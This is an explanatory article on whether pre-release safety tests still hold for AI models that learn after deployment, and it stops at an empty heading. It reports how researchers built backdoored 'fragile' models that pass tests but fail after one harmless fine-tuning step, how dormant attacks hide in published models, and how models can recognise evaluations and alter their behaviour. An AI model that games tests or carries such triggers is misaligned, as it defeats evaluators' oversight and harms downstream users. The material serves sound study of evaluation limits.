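# The frozen-model premise: assuming that properties tested before release persist in use

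## What testing before release assumes about the model

The frozen-model premise is the assumption that whatever testers verified about an AI model before release stays true for as long as people use it. Companies, government institutes and regulators rely on it whenever they treat a pre-release report as a description of the product customers are using months later. Much of the current worry about the premise comes from research on continual learning, in which a model learns from experience after release through the text of a conversation, stored notes or changes to the model itself.

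### The model and the system around it

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Each weight sets the strength of a connection in the network, and training adjusts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through the network for weeks or months, which gives it a broad base of information. In post-training, they refine the model with selected examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says reinforcement learning teaches models to write code and solve science problems, and to be helpful,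 honest and harmless. The same process therefore produces both skills and safe conduct, and both are stored in the same weights.

Evaluators test a checkpoint, which is one saved set of weights. When someone uses the model, its output depends on both those weights and the context window, the text that the model can take into account at once. This text includes the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and any documents. A window of 128,000 tokens (fragments of words) holds about as much as a 300-page book, according to Samuel Knoche's *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*. When an ordinary conversation ends, the model stops using that text, and its weights are unchanged.

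Users rarely interact with a model alone. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that connects several models, including GPT-5, to a chat interface, web access, content filters and other software. Each answer therefore depends on the whole deployed state at that moment: the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions that the provider or a business customer places before the conversation), the context, stored memory, tools and settings.

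### The release cycle

During post-training, developers usually alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification. Next they fix the weights, run a fuller set of safety and capability tests, publish the findings in a model card or system card, and release the product. They then collect feedback, train a new version and test again. An outside evaluator, such as a government AI safety institute, receives the model, tests it and writes a report before the release decision.

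The most important safety decisions are therefore mostly made between the end of training and the start of public use. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models at this stage so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

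*Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues for replacing this cycle of periodic retraining by people, which it calls the "train-then-fix paradigm" and draws as a sawtooth. Its preferred alternative is a learner that never stops searching for a better policy and controls when and how it updates.

### The inference and its missing step

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026) provide notation that can express the premise. Let z(s,t) be the internal state of a system after turn t of session s, where a turn is one exchange and a session is one stretch of use with its own context window. The state may include earlier inputs and outputs, memories, weights and other parameters. Given an input x, the system draws its output from a probability distribution p(· | z(s,t), x). After each turn, an update mechanism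 takes the input, the output and any feedback from the environment, and produces the next state. In a frozen system, the mechanism leaves the state unchanged, so z(s,t) = z(0,0) for every s and t, and the distribution of outputs depends only on x, regardless of who enters it or when.

The reasoning behind a pre-release test then runs as follows.

1. Testers observed property P in the system in state z(0,0).
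2. Users meet the system in state z(s,t).
3. Therefore P holds in use.

The conclusion does not follow without a further premise, either that z(s,t) equals z(0,0) or that P still holds despite any differences between them. Someone with access to the servers can settle the first by comparing files and settings. The second concerns how the system responds to change, which testers who examined only z(0,0) have not examined.

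Whether a tested property persists after a change to the system depends on the property and on the change. A model will still be fluent in French after a note about a user's diet is stored. A finding that the model cannot explain a certain software exploit may no longer hold once the context window contains a document that explains it. Two features of an update, both drawn from the June 2026 research post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, make it easier to defend the claim that a tested property persists. A bounded update can move the system only a limited distance from the tested checkpoint. A legible update takes a form that people can read, such as text notes, so an overseer can see what has changed and remove it if necessary.

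Besides the checkpoint meant for release, evaluators test some fine-tuned variants (versions trained further on new data) and some versions without the safety training, partly to imitate what a customer might do to the model. Pacchiardi and colleagues judge that current practice still assumes a system will either stay as it was or undergo, at most, the sort of fine-tuning these variants imitate. They find the same assumption in the monitors used after release. Developers calibrate those monitors on pre-release tests, so a monitor may raise false alarms about inputs the system has since learned to handle, or miss a kind of failure that did not exist at release.

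### Four levels of learning after release

Pacchiardi and colleagues sort systems by where their learning takes place. The examples in the table are simple illustrations.

| Level | What changes | How long it lasts | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen system | Nothing | No change to last | A program sends customer e-mails to a model one at a time for sorting, with no history attached |
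| Learning within a session | Text in the context window | Until the session ends | A user mentions that she is vegetarian, and later recipes in the same chat leave out meat |
| Learning through an external store | Notes, files or a database outside the model | Across sessions | The chatbot saves a note about her diet and draws on it in a new chat the next week |
| Learning through changed parameters | The weights, or the way the system's parts connect | Across sessions | An office assistant's weights shift every night in response to that day's corrections from staff |

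A single product can combine several levels. Learning through a store or through parameters can also run separately for each user or feed one shared system. The choice matters a great deal for testing, because separate learning produces many diverging systems from one release, while shared learning carries one user's influence to everyone else. The first three levels are already common. When Knoche wrote an essay that was online by the end of January 2026, the fourth was still a research matter for the most advanced models, none of which could learn through its weights during use.

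Pacchiardi and colleagues leave one-off changes out of the taxonomy, such as a business customer fine-tuning a model on its own documents or the provider replacing it with a new version, because these don't involve continuous, autonomous adaptation to experience. For the frozen-model premise, however, the cause of a change doesn't matter. A model that a customer has fine-tuned once is no longer in state z(0,0), so the old test result needs the same extra support as it would after a month of automatic learning.

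Fazl Barez, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), reserves "continual learning" for changes to the weights, which excludes memory. His reason is that an operator can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. One could add that stored text is input to an unchanged function, so testers could in principle cover it by trying long conversations and full memory files, whereas changing the weights changes the function itself. These are good reasons to rank weight changes as the harder case, but they concern how easily someone can anticipate or repair a change. A user whose chatbot has picked up a bad instruction in its memory is still using a system that no one tested in that condition.

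### Why the premise used to be reasonable

Barez explains the premise with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Developers train it on code up to some cutoff date, freeze its weights, test it and release it. The testers establish that CodeBot refuses to write malware and explains why, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. Users then work with the same CodeBot for months while the developers gather feedback for a second version, which also goes through the tests.

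Under these conditions the inference is sound, as far as the model itself goes. In Barez's terms, the model M that the evaluators receive equals the model M that ships. CodeBot learns nothing while people use it, so nobody has to show that its refusals survive learning. The arrangement also saves work, since one report covers every user until the next version. But outsiders must largely take the equality on trust, and Barez concedes that companies disclose little about how often they update their models.

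Now suppose that CodeBot's weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. These updates would be useful because a frozen model trained in January has no information about a library released in March, and it repeats a mistake on a team's code however often the team corrects it. Over six months, though, security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it learns more about how to exploit them. Other users, many of them honest professionals, object to its refusals. If the updates favour whatever satisfies users, CodeBot's threshold for refusing shifts. The safety training is not protected from this, because the updates alter the same weights that store it.

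CodeBot is a thought experiment and has no measured rates of drift. Barez also thought in January 2026 that continual learning at scale was still fairly distant for the most advanced models. But his argument requires only that an accurate report can go out of date even if nobody attacks the model or decides to release something new, which seems hard to dispute.

### Who identified the problem

The concern about language models follows an earlier one about medical devices that learn. Pacchiardi and colleagues credit work by Vokinger and colleagues, which called for monitoring these devices after approval and for standardised tests while they keep learning.

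In her keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, the machine-learning researcher Stephanie Chan (2025) gave an early and clear account of this problem for today's general-purpose models. She spoke at CoLLAS 2025, a conference on continual learning. Her first example was model cards, which report test results from a static model at release. Nobody can assume that these results hold for a model that keeps changing, and the tests are too expensive to repeat continually. Her second example was alignment training by reinforcement learning, which is also too expensive to redo after every change. Frequent testing is also difficult because a model that learns from its test sessions may adapt to the tests.

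Chan raised a more hopeful possibility as a question to her audience. Neural networks tend to lose old knowledge as they acquire new knowledge, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A method that solved this problem in the right way might also preserve safety training.

Knoche's essay argued that much alignment research assumes frozen weights, and that it is unclear how much of it would transfer to models whose weights change. He also gave a reason to doubt that preventing forgetting would be enough. Safety training attaches behaviour to the model's existing concepts, such as what counts as deception or harm. If later learning changes those concepts, a refusal may remain intact but no longer apply to a request that the model now classifies differently. Barez's article, dated 7 January 2026, applied the argument to government testing and regulation. Pacchiardi and colleagues, who cite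 Barez, proposed that evaluators study the path a system takes as it learns. The June post, which credits Knoche, argued that safety work stands to lose its last-mover advantage, which is that safety training and testing currently come last and nothing afterwards changes the model they acted on.

### Two different errors

A test result can mislead even if the model's weights never change after the test. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the expert survey, some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly. If a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, the testers are wrong about the checkpoint they tested. Test questions that leaked into the training data can cause the same kind of error, as can tests that cover too narrow a range of tasks.

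Testers who rely on the frozen-model premise can be right about the checkpoint but wrong about the later system. This is a different error from being misled by a model that games its tests. More realistic tests help against gaming, but even a perfect test reveals only the state the testers examined. Freezing the entire deployed state would prevent the error about the later system, but a model that games its tests would remain just as deceptive.

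One error can lead to the other. In another of Barez's scenarios, CodeBot learns during ordinary use to recognise signs of a safety test, such as formal queries and systematic probing, and becomes more cautious around them than in casual work. The original report was correct when written but no longer describes the model, and the next round of tests will be wrong about the checkpoint it examines. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that even a slight shift in behaviour may make an already fragile estimate useless.

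## Why tests of behaviour cannot vouch for the model after an update

Evaluators who see only a model's answers cannot establish that a tested property will survive a change to the weights, however many questions they ask. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, from the University of Southern California and Google, proved this mathematically in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They also built language models that pass safety tests and then fail them after a single training step on harmless data.

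The result concerns black-box evaluation, in which testers enter inputs and read outputs without inspecting the weights. According to the paper, almost all earlier studies of how updates affect safety relied on such tests to decide that a model was aligned before the update.

### Safe now, and safe after one step

The proof uses two definitions. Let f be a model with weights θ, and let O be a set of forbidden input-output pairs. A pair might be a question about how to build a bomb and an answer with usable instructions. O can be infinite and can vary by product or user. The model is statically aligned if it produces none of the pairs in O. The definition doesn't require the model to be useful, so a model that refused every request could qualify.

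Post-update robustness adds a training step. Training measures a model's errors on a dataset V with a loss function L. The gradient of L gives the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, and gradient descent moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

θ₊ = θ − α∇L(θ; V)

The number α is the step size. A model is robust to V if it still produces no forbidden pair after this one step, for every α ≥ 0. A step of size zero changes nothing, so every robust model is also statically aligned. Bakman and colleagues regard robustness to one step as a minimal requirement, because customers who fine-tune a model usually take hundreds or thousands of steps.

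Their main theorem, which they call the vacuity of black-box evaluation, is that static alignment does not imply robustness, and that no black-box evaluation can certify robustness, even with unlimited queries. Under mild technical conditions, the theorem holds for any non-empty O and V, including a V that is harmless and unrelated to the forbidden pairs.

Given a robust model, one can construct a second model that gives the same output for every input before any update but produces a forbidden output after one update step on V. An evaluator who queries both models before the update gets identical answers and must give both the same verdict. If that verdict is "robust", it is wrong about the second model.

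### Same function, different gradients

A model with only two weights can show how this happens. Let f(x) = b·a·x, with the loss ½(f(x) − y)². The update data consist of one point, x = 1 and y = 1.1, and the step size is 0.1. Weights of 1 and 1 give the same output for every x as weights of 10 and 0.1, because both pairs multiply to 1.

| | Start at a = 1, b = 1 | Start at a = 10, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
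| f(1) before the step | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient for a (error × b) | −0.1 × 1 = −0.1 | −0.1 × 0.1 = −0.01 |
| Gradient for b (error × a) | −0.1 × 1 = −0.1 | −0.1 × 10 = −1 |
| a after the step | 1.01 | 10.001 |
| b after the step | 1.01 | 0.2 |
| f(1) after the step | 1.0201 | 2.0002 |

The balanced model moves a fifth of the way towards the target of 1.1. The unbalanced model overshoots the target by a lot, because its large value of a multiplies the correction to b and then multiplies b itself.

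In this small model, setting a = c and b = 1/c makes the output after the step 1.0001 + 0.01(c² + 1/c²). By choosing c, the builder can therefore produce any output from 1.0201 upwards, but nothing lower. Under the theorem, the builder can choose the output after the update freely. The forbidden output can also belong to an input that does not appear in the update data.

To get there, the proof replaces the two numbers with matrices. It starts from a plain layered network that approximates the robust model, and writes the network's last linear layer as a product W₂W₁. Everything before that layer stays fixed. For any invertible matrix A,

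(W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁) = W₂W₁

so the new weights compute exactly the same function. In the example with two weights, A was the number 10. Suppose now that x₀ is the input whose answer the builder wants to corrupt. Let x̄ be the sum of the inputs in V, each multiplied by the model's current error on it, and let M = AᵀA. Multiplying out one gradient step gives

f₊(x₀) = f(x₀) − α(x̄·x₀)W₂M⁻¹W₂ᵀ − α(W₁x̄)ᵀM(W₁x₀) + α²(W₂W₁x̄)(x̄·x₀)

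The matrix M has no effect on f(x₀), the answer that a tester sees, but it strongly affects f₊(x₀), the answer after the step. The builder picks a direction in the hidden layer (the numbers that pass between W₁ and W₂) and chooses M to stretch it. With enough stretching, the term containing M grows as large as the builder likes, while the other terms stay bounded. The direction determines the term's sign, so the builder can make f₊(x₀) equal any number, including the forbidden one.

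The conditions are modest. The hidden layer needs at least two units, and the model must make some error on V, since otherwise the gradient is zero and the weights don't change. Two further conditions exclude special alignments between x₀ and the update data. The proof uses squared loss, though the authors expect the construction to extend to many other differentiable losses. The construction works for any positive step size fixed in advance, so it does not depend on steps so large that they would wreck any network.

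A further theorem concerns how much misalignment can hide in this way, which Bakman and colleagues measure as the number of forbidden pairs a model produces. In a short summary of the work, they state that one update can bring out up to h − 1 chosen pairs in a network with h hidden units. Each extra pair adds a linear equation for the builder to satisfy, and each extra hidden unit adds an unknown to solve for. The maximum number of pairs therefore grows linearly with the layer's width, and static alignment does not cap it.

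### Why asking more questions does not help

Black-box tests have a more familiar weakness, which affects even a model that never changes. Some models misbehave only on inputs that are rare in the test set but common in use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derived lower bounds on the error of any evaluator of such a model. If one test prompt in 10,000 triggers the bad behaviour, a tester who draws 1,000 prompts at random has about a 90% chance of missing it. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the tester needs about 30,000 prompts.

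In that case a larger or better-chosen test helps, because the bad answer already exists for some input. Before the update, Bakman's fragile twin gives no bad answer to any input. Its flaw is in how the weights will respond to a gradient, which no prompt reveals. The theorem therefore doesn't extend to stored memory, which testers can supply as input.

### Language models that fail after one update

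An existence proof about small linear layers might have little bearing on real language models, so Bakman and colleagues trained fragile versions of two openly available models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, which have about three and seven billion weights. The training rewarded both safe answers at the model's current weights and unsafe answers at the weights it would have after one training step on 32 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and responses.

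The team then ran the same tests on the original and the fragile models before and after one real step of size 0.0001. One test, AdvBench, consists of about 500 harmful instructions, and its score is the share of responses that a separate model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, judged safe. The team repeated the experiment with updates from three other sources: different Alpaca examples, an instruction collection called Dolly, and a set of mathematics problems called GSM8K.

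| AdvBench safety score | Before | Same 32 Alpaca examples | Other Alpaca examples | Dolly | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.975 | 0.973 | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.975 |
| Fragile Llama | 0.954 | 0.085 | 0.094 | 0.223 | 0.923 |
| Original Mistral | 0.852 | 0.809 | 0.851 | 0.788 | 0.786 |
| Fragile Mistral | 0.948 | 0.044 | 0.232 | 0.080 | 0.853 |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral scored better than the original, so a customer choosing on this test alone would have picked the sabotaged model.

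The same method worked for honesty and privacy. One Alpaca step cut the fragile Llama's accuracy on trivia questions from 0.549 to 0.062, because the builders had trained it to give false answers after an update. In the privacy experiment, the model was supposed to withhold facts about invented authors, but its leakage score rose from 0 to 1, meaning it revealed all the facts tested. Its score on general world knowledge fell only from 0.933 to 0.927, so a user who checked only whether the model still worked would have noticed little.

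The failure also lasted, with the fragile Llama's AdvBench score recovering only to 0.185 after 200 training steps on the original Alpaca examples. A version built for a step size of 0.0001 failed at all ten step sizes the team tried between 0.0001 and 0.001.

Some updates had little effect on the fragile Llama. GSM8K updates left it at 0.923, close to where it started, and Dolly updates barely affected its honesty. But for a fragile Llama built and updated with a larger step size of 0.001, one GSM8K step raised the average harm rating on AdvBench from 1.03 to 4.85 on a five-point scale, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

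The method failed to produce a fragile twin at a step size of 0.00001, although in theory one exists for any positive step size. The Llama trained for this setting was visibly unsafe from the start, scoring 0.54 on AdvBench, and the update barely changed its score, to 0.53.

To test the prediction about capacity, the team attached adapters to Llama-3.2-3B. An adapter is a small set of extra trainable weights, and its rank determines how many there are. The team tried to make the model memorise random strings that would surface only after an update. They counted a string as hidden if the model gave it a probability of at most 0.1 before the update and at least 0.9 after it. Between rank 2 and rank 16, the largest number of strings that could be hidden grew roughly in proportion to the rank. The paper's abstract describes this as growth with model scale, which overstates the result, because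 the experiment varied the adapter on a single model.

The twin in the theorem matches its partner on every input, but the fragile language models in the experiments only approximate the behaviour of safe ones, so a sufficiently thorough black-box test might find a difference. The authors reply that a builder can make the model pass any fixed benchmark by adding it to the training data. That answers the objection for public benchmarks. An unseen private test would be harder to prepare for, although the fragile models did pass tests that were not in their training data.

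### Impossibility and likelihood

Bakman and colleagues made their fragile models on purpose, and they leave open whether such extreme fragility ever arises naturally. Their theorem rules out a guarantee that a model that passes its tests will still pass after an update, but it does not estimate how often such models will fail. Quoting the fall from 0.954 to 0.085 as a typical risk of updating a model would misuse the result.

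The experiments contain some evidence that ordinary models are sturdier. With a step size of 0.0001, the original Llama's AdvBench score dropped by at most 0.002 on the four update sets, and the original Mistral's by at most 0.066. The exception came at a step size of 0.001, when the original Mistral broke down after one Alpaca step. The authors call this a degenerate failure.

The two-weight model suggests one reason ordinary training might avoid the worst cases. If a and b start out equal, they receive equal gradients and stay equal throughout training, so they never reach 10 and 0.1 unless someone sets them to those values. But that symmetry belongs to a very simple model, and it would be rash to assume that training a large network offers similar protection.

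Milder damage also occurs when nobody has sabotaged the model. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on randomly chosen harmless examples weakens safeguards about as much as fine-tuning on examples selected because they conflict with safety training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which the loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time multiplies the loss by sixteen, and the earliest steps cause almost none. If so, an ordinary model could easily pass a test after one step and still deteriorate later. The original Llama's stability after one step is therefore weak evidence that it would remain stable for a customer who plans to take two thousand.

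The weight the impossibility result deserves depends partly on what else the evaluator knows. A developer that trained its own model and can account for the data and objectives it used has grounds for thinking that nobody built in a trigger, and black-box scores add to those grounds. Someone who downloads a model from an unknown publisher has only the scores, so in that case the result deserves full weight.

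Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), at ETH Zurich, showed in *Watch your steps* that an attacker could publish a model that behaves normally in safety tests but misbehaves once an unsuspecting user fine-tunes it. The attacker needs no further contact with the model and no knowledge of the user's data. In their experiments, the dormant behaviours included inserting advertisements into answers, dropping safeguards and refusing harmless requests. The compromised models stayed close to normal ones on most standard benchmarks, so a user who checked only the task they had fine-tuned for could easily miss the change.

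The attack failed with some datasets and training settings, leaving the planted behaviour dormant, and the study included no models larger than three billion weights. But an attacker who publishes a model for thousands of people to adapt does not need to succeed with all of them.

### What access to the weights adds

A tester who has the weights can apply an update, as a customer would, and run the tests again. This immediately exposes the fragile Llama if the tester picks the right update. But a tester who used GSM8K at a step size of 0.0001 would see a score of 0.923 and might well declare the model robust. Post-update testing therefore supports a claim about the updates tried and others close to them, and extending the claim further requires a separate argument.

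Disturbing the weights in a general way takes less computing. Gloaguen and colleagues found that adding random noise to a compromised model's weights, or rounding them from 16 bits to 4, brought out the planted behaviour without any fine-tuning. In one compromised Llama, the share of answers containing the advertisement rose from 0.3% to 91.8% after rounding to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits revealed nothing, so the disturbance has to be large enough. An attacker who expected such checks might train a model to withstand them.

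*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) compares attacks that alter a model's weights or internal activations with attacks that alter only its inputs. The success of some tampering attacks correlated with the success of input attacks that the evaluators had held back. Testers can therefore use tampering to learn something about a model that will never change, as well as about one that will. *TamperBench* (2026) collects many tampering methods in one toolkit, covering both harmless and hostile fine-tuning. It measures general ability alongside safety, which helps testers distinguish a model that has become dangerous from one that has stopped working properly.

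Researchers can also look for fragility directly in the weights. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* and *When Safety Routing Breaks* both study sharpness, roughly how abruptly a model's behaviour changes as its weights move. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* argues that measuring sharpness could help predict a failure before anyone fine-tunes the model. That would be an advance on trying updates one by one, but such predictions still need to be tested on models deliberately built to fool them.

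Another option is to restrict the update. Bakman and colleagues list the update rule among the things that certification could examine, along with the weights and the behaviour after the update. However, limiting how far the weights may move does not necessarily limit how much the behaviour changes. In the example of the model with two weights, the unbalanced version moved about seven times as far in weight space as the balanced one, but its output changed about fifty times as much. To work out how much behaviour could change within a given weight limit, the tester has to know how sensitive the particular model is, which requires access to its weights. Developers have also tried to train models to resist harmful updates, but adaptive attacks have defeated several of these defences.

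Testing the effects of an update is easier when the update is known in advance. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents can test the result and discard it if it fails. When a system learns from its users, the update data do not yet exist during evaluation, so testers can only try samples of what users might later provide.

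## Architectures that update their weights during use

Test-time training means making gradient updates to some or all of a model's weights while the model is in use. Research groups at Google, Stanford, MIT and elsewhere have built language models that do this. Whether a pre-release test still describes such a model depends mainly on whether the system keeps the updated weights after the input ends. The frozen-model premise can still hold if the system discards them, but if it keeps them, users get a model that has been trained further since the test.

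### A layer that trains while it reads

A language model has to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The Transformer, the standard architecture, does this with attention. It stores two vectors for every earlier token, a key and a value, and compares each new token with all the stored keys. Recall is almost exact, but the computation per token grows with the length of the text. Recurrent networks compress all earlier tokens into a hidden state of fixed size, which keeps the computation per token constant but loses detail.

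Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, proposed making the hidden state a small model with its own weights W. In the basic version, the layer takes one step of gradient descent for each token x(t) it reads:

W(t) = W(t−1) − η∇ℓ(W(t−1); x(t))

Here η is the step size and ℓ is a reconstruction loss:

ℓ(W; x(t)) = ‖f(θ_K x(t); W) − θ_V x(t)‖²

The matrices θ_K and θ_V turn the token into a key and a value, and f is the small model. The loss is low when f, given the key, returns the value. The training data is the text itself, so no one has to label it. To produce its output, the layer multiplies the token by a third matrix, θ_Q, and passes the result through the updated f, so updates to W from earlier text affect later answers.

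Sun and colleagues call training before release the outer loop. It sets the three matrices and the rest of the network so that the small updates to W help predict the next token. In use, those weights stay fixed and only W changes. The team built models with 125 million to 1.3 billion weights and, for speed, computed the gradients in batches of 16 tokens. Their models' predictions kept improving as the text grew longer, whereas those of Mamba, a recurrent network, stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens.

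For simplicity, let W be a single number that starts at 0, let every token have a key k and a value v of 1, and let η be 0.5. With the loss ½(Wk − v)², the gradient is (Wk − v)k.

| Token | W before | Gradient | W after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.875 |

Each step closes half of the remaining gap. (The loss in the paper has no ½, which would double the gradient and take W to 1 in a single step.)

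### Whether the weights reset

Suppose one user entered those three tokens and a second user now enters a query with a key of 1. If the system has reset W, the query retrieves 0, as it would have in the evaluators' tests. If W persists, the query retrieves 0.875, which can't be explained from the second user's text alone.

When a system resets its changing weights, W, at the start of each session, its state returns to z(0,0) in the notation of Pacchiardi and colleagues. Within the session, W is an intermediate quantity in a larger calculation. The fixed parts of the network and the starting value of W determine how the system responds to any sequence of tokens, so the same complete input produces the same distribution of outputs no matter who enters it or when. Such a system belongs with chatbots that learn only within a session, even though its weights change.

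Resetting also makes the impossibility theorem of Bakman and colleagues a weaker objection to testing. A tester who could only ask questions missed the flaw in their fragile model because asking questions did not trigger the training step. In a system that trains on its input and then resets, entering text triggers that step, so the tester can see the answers that follow. Finding the right text is still difficult, and the text may be very long.

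If the weights persist, the same full input can produce different answers on different days. The same data can also leave different weights depending on the order in which it arrives. For example, a second user's three tokens might pair the same key with a value of 0. If they arrive after the first user's tokens, W falls from 0.875 to about 0.11. If they arrive first, W stays at 0 and then climbs to 0.875. Testers would have to sample sequences of earlier inputs as well as questions, and each user or site with its own copy of W would follow its own sequence.

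### Titans and end-to-end training

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, combined attention over nearby text with a long-term memory for everything earlier. The memory M is a small neural network that learns to map keys to values as it reads:

M(t) = (1 − α(t))M(t−1) + S(t)

S(t) = η(t)S(t−1) − θ(t)∇ℓ(M(t−1); x(t))

The gradient is large when a token differs from what the memory predicts, and the designers treat its size as a measure of surprise. S carries some of that surprise forward, so the memory also absorbs the text that follows a surprising passage. The number α(t) sets how much of the memory is erased at each step, from nothing at 0 to everything at 1. If it stayed at 0.1 and later tokens contributed no gradient or leftover surprise, the 0.875 in the example would shrink to about 0.11 after 20 tokens. Forgetting could gradually remove one user's influence from a memory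 that persisted.

Training fixes how the system calculates α, η and θ, but their values depend on the token being read. Whoever writes the input has some influence over how strongly the system learns from it and how much older material it erases, which an attacker might exploit. The vectors that encode knowledge of the task and the matrices that produce the keys and values stay fixed in use. Each new sequence starts from a memory state learned in training.

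The Titans models had 170 million to 760 million weights, and the paper reports that they can handle more than two million tokens. *Titans Revisited* (2025) found those results hard to reproduce because the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear.

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, dropped the reconstruction task. Their model trains on the user's text by predicting the next token, as in pre-training. It takes one training step about every 1,000 tokens and changes only the MLP layers in the last quarter of the network. MLP layers process each token separately and hold much of a Transformer's stored knowledge. Attention reaches back only 8,000 tokens, so the model's record of anything earlier lies mostly in the updated weights. A version with three billion weights, given a text of 128,000 tokens, predicted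 slightly better than a model with full attention and ran 2.7 times faster.

The changed layers reset between documents, so the model is still one fixed function. But a test never triggers an update if its question and answer total fewer than 1,000 tokens. Many standard safety questions are a sentence long, and a benchmark of such questions would test only the starting weights. An input of 128,000 tokens triggers roughly 128 updates. The model also trains on its own output once that output fills a batch, so the first part of a long answer can change the weights that generate the rest.

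Compression can also lose details of a long input. Tandon and colleagues hid a pass-key in a long text and tested whether models could retrieve it. At 128,000 tokens, the model with full attention succeeded 99% of the time and their own model 6%. A system prompt is also a short text far back in a long input. The experiment didn't involve instructions, which a model may retain better than random strings. Still, an operator who relies on a prompt forbidding medical dosage advice would want to know whether the model obeys it 100,000 tokens later.

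Each block that changes during use also contains a second MLP layer that stays frozen, which the team describes as safe storage for what the model learned in pre-training. This layer might also preserve some safety training, but the changing layers are close to the output, where they could still outweigh the frozen one.

### Nested Learning and Hope

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) describe a neural network as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. A standard Transformer in use has only the two extremes, attention that adapts to every token and MLP layers that never change. Their architecture, Hope, adds intermediate speeds through a chain of MLP blocks that update on different schedules. Each block collects error signals over a chunk of text and then changes its weights once. With chunks of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, for instance,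 a 50,000-token document would change the fastest block 50 times, the middle one five times and the slowest not at all.

Hope also replaces attention with a modified version of the Titans memory. The parts of Titans that produce the keys, the values, the step size and the rate of forgetting stay fixed after training, but in Hope they change as text arrives, so how Hope learns changes along with what it has learned. Evaluators who have measured how Hope responds to one kind of text can't assume that it would respond the same way a million tokens later.

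In one variant that Behrouz and colleagues describe, each faster block returns to a learned starting point when the context of the slower block above it ends. They also classify test-time training as a form of in-context learning, because the knowledge it acquires disappears with the context. But they recommend building models that have no separate training and test phases and that manage their knowledge continually. A company that followed this advice would have no finished checkpoint to give evaluators, only a copy of the system as it was on a given day.

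Very long inputs blur the difference between models that reset and models that keep their changes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that a fine-tuned Hope model scored above 90% on BABILong, a test of reasoning over facts scattered through long texts, at a length of ten million tokens, or nearly eighty 300-page books. An assistant that reset only after that much text could work for one customer for a long time, in effect as a private model, before returning to its tested state. The premise would hold formally, but testers could cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

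These results come from systems that are small by current standards. The largest Hope model had 1.3 billion weights, although the team also converted an existing eight-billion-weight Llama model by replacing its MLP layers and training it further.

### SEAL and updates that stay

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, a system that writes its own training data and makes lasting changes to its weights. When SEAL receives a new passage, it writes a "self-edit", a list of statements that follow from the passage. An automated process then fine-tunes the model on these statements using a small adapter. Afterwards, the model must answer questions about the passage without seeing it.

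A separate stage of reinforcement learning trains the model to write useful self-edits. The model generates several for each passage. The training procedure applies each edit to a copy of the model, tests the copy, and then trains the original model to write more edits like the one that helped most. Testing one edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because it requires a round of fine-tuning.

The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, using passages from a reading-comprehension dataset called SQuAD.

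| Training on one passage | Accuracy without the passage |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the untrained model's own statements | 39.7% |
| The passage and statements written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| SEAL | 47.0% |

When the model learned from 200 passages in one run, SEAL reached 43.8%. In another experiment, a Llama model with one billion weights chose its own training settings for visual puzzles. Its choices led to correct answers 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before reinforcement learning, but the team had picked a small set of puzzles they knew the model could solve with suitable training.

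SEAL has one advantage for evaluators over Titans and Hope because its self-edits are text, which an overseer can read and block before the model learns from them. The resulting weight changes are much harder to read, however, and harmless-looking statements may have side effects. SEAL's reward also depends only on task performance, so an edit that improved answers about a passage but weakened the model's refusals would still receive full reward.

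Zweiger and colleagues also gave the model a stream of passages, updated it after each one and retested it on all the earlier ones. Accuracy on the earlier passages declined gradually as edits accumulated but didn't collapse. *STABLE* (2025) identifies the lack of any check on edits as a key weakness of SEAL and adds a gate that measures how much an edit disturbs the model, then accepts it, scales it down or rejects it. A provider could put a refusal test in such a gate. Each edit would then be tested before it took effect, much as a model is tested before release, but the gate would protect only the behaviour it measured.

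### Training on a single problem

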